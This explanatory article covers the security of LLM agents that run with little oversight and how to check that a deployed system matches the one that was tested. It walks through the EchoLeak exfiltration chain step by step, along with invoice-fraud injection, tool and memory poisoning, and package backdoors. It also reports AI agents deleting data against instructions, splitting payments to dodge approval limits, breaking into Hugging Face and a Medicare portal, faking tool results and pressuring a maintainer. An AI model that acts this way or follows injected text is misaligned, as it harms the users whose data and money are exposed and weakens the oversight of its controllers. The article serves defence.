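# Securing LLM agents that act with little human oversight, and checking that the shipped system is the one that was tested

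## What an agent consists of, and what it means for a shipped system to match a tested one

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it produces only text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function that performs a task such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and, increasingly, handle money, often with nobody checking each step.

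Agents raise a security problem because they take in text from many sources, some of them hostile, and their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. A firm that buys an agent may see test results for it, but those results help only if the system the firm now uses is the one that was tested.

### One pass through the loop

Take an invented but ordinary case. A software vendor runs an accounts-payable agent for a manufacturing company. The agent reads supplier emails, looks up purchase orders and can release payments of up to 5,000 euros without approval. Larger payments wait for a clerk. One pass goes like this:

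1. A supplier emails an invoice for 3,200 euros and cites a purchase order. The arrival of the email starts the agent; no employee has typed a request.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the model's input, or context: the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the text of the email.
3. The harness sends the context to the model. The output is a short structured piece of text with the name of the purchase-order tool and the order number. This is a tool call.
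4. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result to the context. The order exists, the amount agrees, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery.
5. The harness sends the longer context to the model again. This time the output is a call to the payment tool, for 3,200 euros to the supplier's account.
6. The harness compares the amount with the 5,000-euro limit, submits the payment to the bank and appends the bank's confirmation.
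7. The third output is an ordinary message, "Invoice paid", with no tool call in it. That ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. Codex sends the whole conversation history with each request. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model may not have the full history late in a long task.

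The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into a payment, so the harness is where a hard limit can be enforced. A line in the system prompt forbidding payments above 5,000 euros is only more text in the model's context, as is the supplier's email. The interface that Bolin describes labels messages with roles of differing priority, but a role only indicates how much weight the content should have. Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, exploits this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent produced and received, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The closing message "Invoice paid" is part of the transcript, so it doesn't prove that the money was sent.

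Everything that shapes the agent's behaviour in service makes up the deployed system. In the example that means:

- the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the numerical precision at which they run;
- the system prompt;
- the three tools, their descriptions and the credentials they use;
- any filters that screen text on its way in or out;
- the routing rules that decide which model or server handles a request;
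- the harness, including the 5,000-euro limit and the rule that a new email starts a run.

The vendor does not control all of this. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server writes one message at the top of the prompt and decides the order of the items that follow it. Agents also reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers during a run.

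### From approving every action to reading the logs

Human oversight of an agent varies in degree. At one end, a person approves each action before the harness carries it out. Further along, a person approves only some actions, or watches the run and steps in when something looks wrong. At the far end, people read the logs after the agent has acted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses a five-step scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. With the accounts-payable agent, the clerk is an approver for payments above 5,000 euros and at most an observer for those below.

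*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes an agent's tools, which define the actions open to it, from its configuration, which determines how far it acts without direction. Cutting the limit from 5,000 euros to zero would leave the agent with the same three tools but no freedom to spend. Business products make such settings easy to change. Staufer and colleagues report that actions on HubSpot's Breeze platform need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. They also list six products whose deployed agents often start on a trigger, such as a new email, and finish without human involvement.

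Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most direct figures on how much humans check agents in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its programming interface (API) and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents that pay invoices.

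Anthropic also found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That seems plausible for programming, where somebody is at the screen and can test the code before release. The argument applies poorly to the accounts-payable agent, which works whenever email arrives, with nobody there to interrupt it.

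Stein estimated from downloads of public MCP packages that action tools, which do things like editing, sending or paying, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These percentages are rough because a download does not prove that any agent called the tool. Financial transactions were among the fast-growing areas with potentially high stakes.

### Who can see what

Six parties matter in the example, and their views of the system differ a good deal.

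| Party | In the example | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Weights, training, its own test results |
| Host | The company whose servers run the model, often the developer itself | Loaded files, precision, routing, each request and answer |
| Deployer | The software vendor | System prompt, tools, harness and logs; of the model, a name and its answers |
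| Buyer | The manufacturing company | Payments, approval requests, whatever the vendor chooses to share |
| Auditor | A firm that the buyer or a regulator appoints | Whatever the contract opens up; otherwise public documents and the system's answers |
| Attacker | Anyone who can get text in front of the agent | Perhaps only whether a payment arrives |

No single party sees the whole system. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably join separate API requests into one agent's session or observe whether a customer has people reviewing the results later. The vendor, in turn, cannot see what runs behind the API. A response usually includes the model's name, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that this name is the provider's own assertion. The paper found no public mechanism for checking that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name are the ones the provider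 evaluated. An attacker needs less access than either party and can start with only an address that accepts invoices.

### Four meanings of "the same system"

Suppose the vendor tested the accounts-payable agent in March, and in October the buyer asks whether it is still the same system. The question could mean at least four things.

The claim that a shipped system matches the tested one may mean that its files are the same, so that the weights, harness code and stored prompt in October are bit for bit identical to those tested in March. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so anyone who has the current file and the old hash can check whether they match. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps earlier versions available. A buyer who uses a system through a closed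 API can't make this check because they have no file to hash.

Or the buyer may mean the configuration, which covers which components are connected and with what settings. All the model files can match even after somebody has raised the payment limit to 50,000 euros, loosened a filter or added a tool that edits suppliers' bank details. The configuration can also stay the same while the model changes. Providers often offer a model under an alias, a name that they may later point to a different snapshot (one fixed, identifiable version). If the vendor's settings contain an alias, they can be identical to those used in March while the system runs a different model.

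A narrower reading concerns whether the host processed a given request, such as an invoice, with the specified model at the specified precision. The host might have sent the request to a smaller model at a busy hour, or used a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to reduce running costs and produces slightly different outputs. Evidence of this kind covers one answer at a time, so proof about one payment does not extend to the next.

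The buyer cares whether the agent still pays, holds and refuses invoices as it did in the test. Matching files, configuration and computation do not guarantee the same behaviour.

Part of the reason is that models usually pick each piece of output at random from the likely candidates, so the same invoice can lead to a payment on one run and a query to the clerk on the next. *The name is not the model* reports a small experiment that put 100 harmful requests to a Gemini model, and 36 of the decisions flipped between runs. Two test runs of an unchanged agent can therefore easily produce different scores. An agent's behaviour has to be described as a rate, and the chance that it gets every task right falls as the number of tasks grows. In an example from Anthropic's guide to agent testing, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³). An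 accounts-payable agent that handled 99% of invoices correctly would, if its errors were independent, get through a hundred of them without a mistake about 37% of the time.

Even without randomness, the guarantee would fail because the inputs change. The testers wrote the March emails, but the October emails come from suppliers, and perhaps from someone posing as one, whose invoice contains an instruction to pay into a new account. The agent could send 4,900 euros to a stranger even if every file, setting and computation matched the tested version. In *AI Identity*, a review of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make the same point about credentials, which can prove what an agent is but give no assurance of what it will do. They note that an attacker can inject a prompt, steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the underlying model.

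Matching test results also don't show that the model is the same. A substitute model could handle all 200 of the March test emails exactly as the original did, then handle the next one differently.

### Why a test result belongs to one system

Suppose the March testers sent the agent 500 hostile emails and 5 of them produced a wrongful payment. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, was 1%. That figure is evidence only about the snapshot, prompt, tools, filters and harness that the testers used, facing attacks like theirs. With another model the rate might be 0.2% or 20%, and a buyer couldn't tell which from the March result. So a buyer who relies on a security test also needs a way to check that the shipped system matches the tested one. That check is only as useful as the test itself, and if it shows that nothing has changed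 since March, the agent still has the weakness that let 1% of the attacks succeed.

Published results seldom come close to this. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of agent-specific safety tests for only 4 of the 30 products they examined. They also found few evaluations that covered the model together with its tools and harness, and they warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider link a published evaluation to the system answering requests. *The Moving Target* (2026) proposes that each trust score carry a date and apply to a single checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, with a new measurement for the next one. Its audit left out closed commercial APIs, where buyers would have the most trouble noticing a new checkpoint.

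All of this assumes that the system does not change as it runs. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep updating from what they encounter in use. An accounts-payable agent of that kind would learn from each month's invoices, so by October the running agent would no longer be the March version, even if the vendor, the host and the developer had changed nothing.

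## How text from outside takes control of an agent

In the March test described above, 5 of 500 hostile emails produced a wrongful payment. The sender needs no password or access to the vendor's servers, because the harness passes the text of the email to the model.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the result of the purchase-order lookup and the supplier's email all go into one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

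In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained a different instruction. A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, somebody types database code into a field meant for, say, a username, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

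Goodside's attack was direct, since the attacker's text was the user's input. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in content that the system will read later while working for somebody else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this form in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on applications built around GPT-4. One of their attacks used two instructions. The first was in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and the second was in text retrieved by a particular search query. The indirect form matters more for an agent that works unattended, because the attacker never has to log in.

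In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. The post therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

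Developers try to mark the boundary with the message roles mentioned earlier. Special markers in the token sequence label text as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much of this labelling the model retains internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

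The next test ran the classifier on real conversations. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, passages written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled them as user text. Across four models, text that sounded like a user still scored 76–88% as user text when the markers labelled it as tool output, as they would a supplier's email.

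The scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Stating in plain words that the next passage came from the user raised the score. The correlation could have other causes, but in a related attack that used forged reasoning, rewording the forgery to remove the model's characteristic style, without changing its argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. The four models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements may not hold for the largest commercial models, though the forged-reasoning attack worked on several of those.

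### Ways in

Any source that the harness reads from can carry an injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website's contributors can plant instructions as well as its owner, so even an honest owner's pages can carry them. The text need not be visible to a person. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections in a Web-Scale Corpus Rode in HTTP* summarises a study with 15,387 confirmed injections, just over half of which were in response headers, the metadata that a server sends with a page. The researchers selected part of their sample because it matched signs of injection, so that share cannot be taken as an estimate for the whole web. Header text is harmless unless the agent's fetching tool passes it to the model.

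Outsiders can get text to the accounts-payable agent through email and documents, since anybody can send an invoice. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening model to follow.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for an attack. They are in the context from the start, so an instruction hidden in one (tool poisoning) reaches the model before any email does. The operator of an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and can also bypass the model by putting the attack in the server's own code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a summary of a report by the security foundation OWASP, describes an MCP package called postmark-mcp, whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent data out.

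An attack through an agent's stored memory can take effect long after it is planted. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which an outsider persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution". The agent's memory file linked to the document on GitHub, where the outsider could still edit it. The outsider later added "holidays" that prescribed certain behaviour, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and remove people from the chat server, and sent unauthorised emails. Anyone who reviewed the memory file on the first day would have found a link to a harmless document. In the running example, a false note that a supplier has changed banks could enter memory in March and misdirect a payment in October.

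Messages from other agents are also text from outside, and a model has the same trouble establishing who wrote them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, cite a benchmark in which malicious requests inside plausible agent-to-agent conversations caused security breaches in up to 60% of cases. Names are also weak evidence of who sent a message. In another of the Shapira cases, an attacker took over an agent by changing a display name and contacting the agent through a different channel.

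An attacker who compromises a software package that an agent runs on does not have to persuade the model of anything. Developers build harnesses from public packages such as LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to pass requests to models. According to Help Net Security, an attacker stole LiteLLM's publishing credential in March 2026 through a compromised security scanner and used it to publish two backdoored versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The versions were available for about three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Automated builds and repeat installations inflate such counts, so the number of agents affected is unknown. The article attributes the attack to an autonomous bot, hackerbot-claw, and claims that nobody directed it after launch, but gives no forensic evidence for that. If the accounts-payable harness had installed one of these versions,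 the attacker's code would have run alongside the 5,000-euro check, possibly with access to the payment credentials, and the check would have given little protection.

### Ways out

An attacker who controls the model's output still needs a tool or a side effect that reaches the outside world.

Data leaks through links and images are the hardest to notice. A web address can contain data, which the server's owner receives when something loads the address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search the user's inbox and visit an attacker's web address with the findings added to it. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not show up in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring.

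Ordinary messages also work, and they have the advantage for the attacker of coming from a colleague's account. Code execution is more dangerous because code can do whatever the machine permits. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security firm Salt Labs recently attacked Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. Manus recognised a plain hidden instruction and warned the user, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to follow the instruction before a safeguard was triggered. They then sent a harmless piece of code in an obscure notation. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, and warned the user afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

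Lists of approved commands can fail if an attacker can change the environment in which the commands run. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor that let an attacker do this, so that a harmless, automatically approved command delivered the attacker's code.

A payment tool needs no such ingenuity, since the tool call is itself the loss.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

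Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that one email from a stranger could make it leak that material. The flaw has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the chain:

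1. The attacker sends an employee a long email with many headed sections on everyday subjects such as onboarding or leave of absence. The same instructions appear under each heading, because Copilot retrieves passages that resemble the user's question and the attacker can't know what the employee will ask.
2. Microsoft's injection filter lets the email through. It reads as a set of requests to the human recipient and never mentions an AI.
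3. Some time later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieves part of the email and places it in the context beside internal documents.
4. Following the email, the model selects the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but the filter misses an alternative notation for them.
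6. The employee's browser tries to load the image without a click. A security policy restricts images to approved domains, so the researchers route the request through a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain, which fetches the attacker's address and so hands over the data.

The email also contained a request never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons", so Copilot's answer did not name its source.

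"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Somebody still has to use Copilot for the email to enter the context, as the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) makes explicit. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it isn't evidence of an actual theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and reported no known use against customers.

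Steps 5 and 6 are conventional web flaws. Fixing either would have stopped this leak, but the model would still have followed the instructions in the email. Willison, in a post under the same title, groups EchoLeak with similar leaks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

### The same attack on an invoice

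The accounts-payable agent can lose money without the full trifecta, because the attacker wants a transfer and doesn't need any secret. Suppose the attacker learns from a discarded delivery note that the manufacturer has an open order for 4,900 euros with a real supplier. The attacker sends an email in that supplier's name, with an invoice that cites the order. The email includes a quoted reply in which the manufacturer's accounts manager appears to confirm the supplier's new bank details and approve the payment.

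The harness puts all of this into the context. The model calls the purchase-order tool, which confirms that the order exists, the amount matches and the goods have arrived. The model then outputs a payment call with the account number from the email. The harness finds that 4,900 is below 5,000 and submits the payment. Every check has worked, but none covered the bank account. The closing message is again "Invoice paid".

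Whether this attack succeeds depends on the design of the payment tool. The email can redirect the money if the tool accepts an account number from the model, but not if the harness takes the number from a supplier register that the model can't edit. A later section covers structural limits of this kind. A filter would have little to detect, because the email contains no command to disregard earlier instructions and is ordinary invoice fraud that could also fool a clerk.

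### What has turned up in real use

In April 2026, Google published a survey of prompt injections on the open web. Its researchers searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot, for familiar injection phrases. They had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and people checked what remained. Most raw matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries or promote a business, and notices to keep AI agents away, one of which led to a page that never finishes loading. A few were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the total may still be small.

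A search for known phrases would also miss a forged invoice, and web archives don't contain private mail, so the survey can't show that email attacks are rare. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, which fits Google's forecast of larger and more sophisticated attacks.

The OWASP report draws on published flaws and breaches. Its 2025 edition listed plausible threats. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 edition ties nearly every category of risk to documented cases and links prompt injection to six of OWASP's ten categories. Of the 53 agent projects the report tracks, 28 are coding agents, so it has little evidence about agents that handle invoices. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22). These counts depend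 partly on how diligently a project looks for flaws and publishes them, so they are a poor measure of which projects are most dangerous.

Researchers keep finding new ways to take control of agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks that different teams published within about ten days in July. In one, another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail by forging the user's click that starts a built-in task. The attack works without injected text because the agent doesn't check where the click came from.

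EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the Manus case and the Chrome attack were all demonstrations by researchers. The clearest hostile attacks, those involving LiteLLM and postmark-mcp, came through software packages. That may be because attackers find packages easier to use, or because a poisoned package, unlike a persuasive email, leaves a public trace.

### Whether agents will always fall for it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that looking for instructions hidden in data misses much of the problem. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The hard part is determining whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all outside content will ignore true approvals as well as false ones.

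They build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the authority for sending it. An attacker falsifies one of these details so that the action would be proper if the detail were true. The forged reply from the accounts manager falsifies both the sender and the authority.

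Suppose an agent reads an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and that the manager has confirmed it. In one case the email is true, and in the other an attacker has written an identical email. If the agent's observations are the same in both cases after every check it can make, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It then has a probability p of paying the attacker in the second case and 1 − p of blocking the real supplier in the first. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however good the model is.

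That proof is correct, and it would hold equally for a human clerk with the same information, but it assumes that such an indistinguishable pair exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they haven't proved this for every deployment and that a trusted check can distinguish the two situations. They base the "always" in their title on an informal claim that attackers can invent contexts endlessly, while each check covers only some of them.

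That claim looks weak for the accounts-payable agent. A payment depends on a few facts (the supplier, account, order, delivery and amount), and the company can confirm each of them without relying on the email. For example, it can search the manager's sent mail or phone the supplier on the number already on file. The claim is much more persuasive for an assistant with authority to answer any email on any subject, because there is no such short list of facts to check.

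The two errors also differ in cost. Suppose one change-of-account request in 1,000 is fraudulent and would cost 4,900 euros. Paying every request unchecked would then lose an average of 4.90 euros per request, so a 3-euro phone call is worth making every time. This makes the trade-off far less alarming, but the theorem still holds, because an agent that waits for a phone call is no longer fully autonomous.

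Their main experiment supports a somewhat different conclusion from the theorem. In 150 scenarios, the user had authorised an email assistant only to read email, and an attacking model rewrote its email for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not been rewritten. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user inside the thread, which Sonnet treated as the user's own words. But the harness had the information that the whole thread came from outside. A model that kept track of this could have treated the quotation as an unconfirmed claim, so much of the 96.7% looks like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, which better models might reduce. The system prompt also forbade the assistant to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the most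 sensible response to a doubtful email.

Another of their experiments involved no forged authority. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message 65 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6 times. Adding one sentence that explicitly required sign-off for external communication cut the count to 12 for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear limits appear to help, at least when nobody is trying to get around them.

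Ye and colleagues conclude that a robust defence requires models that correctly perceive who is speaking. That would stop an email disguised as an instruction from the clerk, but not an email that the model correctly attributes to a supplier and that contains false bank details. Detecting the false details requires a check against a source outside the text, because neither better training nor a better filter can supply the real ones.

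David C thinks injection may never be fully preventable and advises against using an LLM where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. For the accounts-payable agent, losses could exceed the 5,000-euro limit, because it applies to each payment and an attacker who gets one invoice through can send another.

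## How agents do damage with no attacker

An agent can make a harmful tool call even when nobody has tampered with its input. Suppose the vendor's system prompt tells the accounts-payable agent to clear every invoice by the end of the month, and a genuine invoice for 9,000 euros is waiting for approval from a clerk who is on holiday. The agent splits it into two payments of 4,500 euros, each small enough not to need approval, and releases both. A filter for injected text would not catch this, because the context contains no injected text.

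Three faults combined to produce that payment. The instruction didn't cover absent clerks, the agent bypassed a limit that should have sent the invoice to a person, and the harness checked each payment without totaling the payments for each invoice. Most real cases also involve more than one cause, and it helps to distinguish them because fixing one might leave the others in place.

### More access than the task needs

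OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a design that lets a model's wrong output do damage, whatever made the output wrong. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools do more than the task requires, for example a supplier lookup that can also edit bank details. It has excessive permissions if a tool's credentials allow more access than the task requires, such as a database account that can write when the agent only needs to read. It has excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. These flaws do harm only when something else goes wrong, so excessive agency is usually one of several causes of an incident.

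In the best-known early case, from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose users program through a chat window. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then erased his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that he could not get the data back, though he later restored it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation is generated text like the rest of its output and is poor evidence of what went wrong. Lemkin's instruction could not block the deletion because it was only text in the agent's context, and the agent still had credentials that could write to the live database. Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

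The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more recent case of excessive permissions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, but the connection reached the whole public internet. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

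The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July 2026 and ended all the runs within an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It now requires a justification for internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

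Open access doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also varied by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These numbers are too small to rank the models, especially since one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, but they suggest that the same permission can be much riskier with some models than with others.

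### Instructions that leave something out

An agent told to "clear the overdue invoices" may pay disputed ones if its context contains nothing about the dispute, whereas a clerk given the same instruction would probably leave them out.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a small case of an underspecified instruction from the company's training runs. An agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular moment in April 2025. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The instruction specified a result without limiting the means, and the browser had more rights than posting a message requires. Nothing stopped the agent, and the automated scoring rewarded it, which made similar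 behaviour more likely in later tasks. OpenAI is now extending its use of training rewards that discourage such behaviour.

More explicit instructions should help, but agents may not follow them. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite an explicit instruction.

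### Carrying on past the authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the later trouble. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could still reach a shared internal service for installing software packages, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

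METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had quickly found a way to compute the flags without exploiting anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check,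 so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence on motive. But the agents often identified the attack in their reasoning as outside the scope of the exercise. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then gave reaching the solution as a reason to continue.

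METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The two organisations agreed on the questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts and could not run the main model themselves. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but they are a reason to check an agent's log against records that the agent can't write to, such as the bank statement for the accounts-payable agent.

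Many of the attacking agents stopped on 12 July because their runs ended, though METR could not establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, after agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

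OpenAI has since removed the package service from these test environments, restricted outbound connections and expanded automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It claims the current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so catching it would be weak evidence that the monitor can catch a different one.

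On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medicine spending used a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of its requests and the agent found a way round the blocks. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The portal's blocks were too weak to keep the agent out, and evidently no rule in the agent's harness made it stop when it was blocked.

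Nobody appears to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found the activity in August, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, and emailed a public disclosures mailbox on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The government has set up a taskforce on AI-related incidents and asked for the data to move to a better-protected platform. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

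Between the breach and the notification, Australia's cyber security agency published advice on this subject (ASD, 2026). It recommends live monitoring, a way to halt agents, and explicit limits on what they may plan and execute alone. In this case, a way to halt the agent would have been useless without the monitoring.

### Taking a live system for a test

A tool call that is harmless in a simulation can be a crime on a live network. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding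 with the company that supplied the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag they were meant to find.

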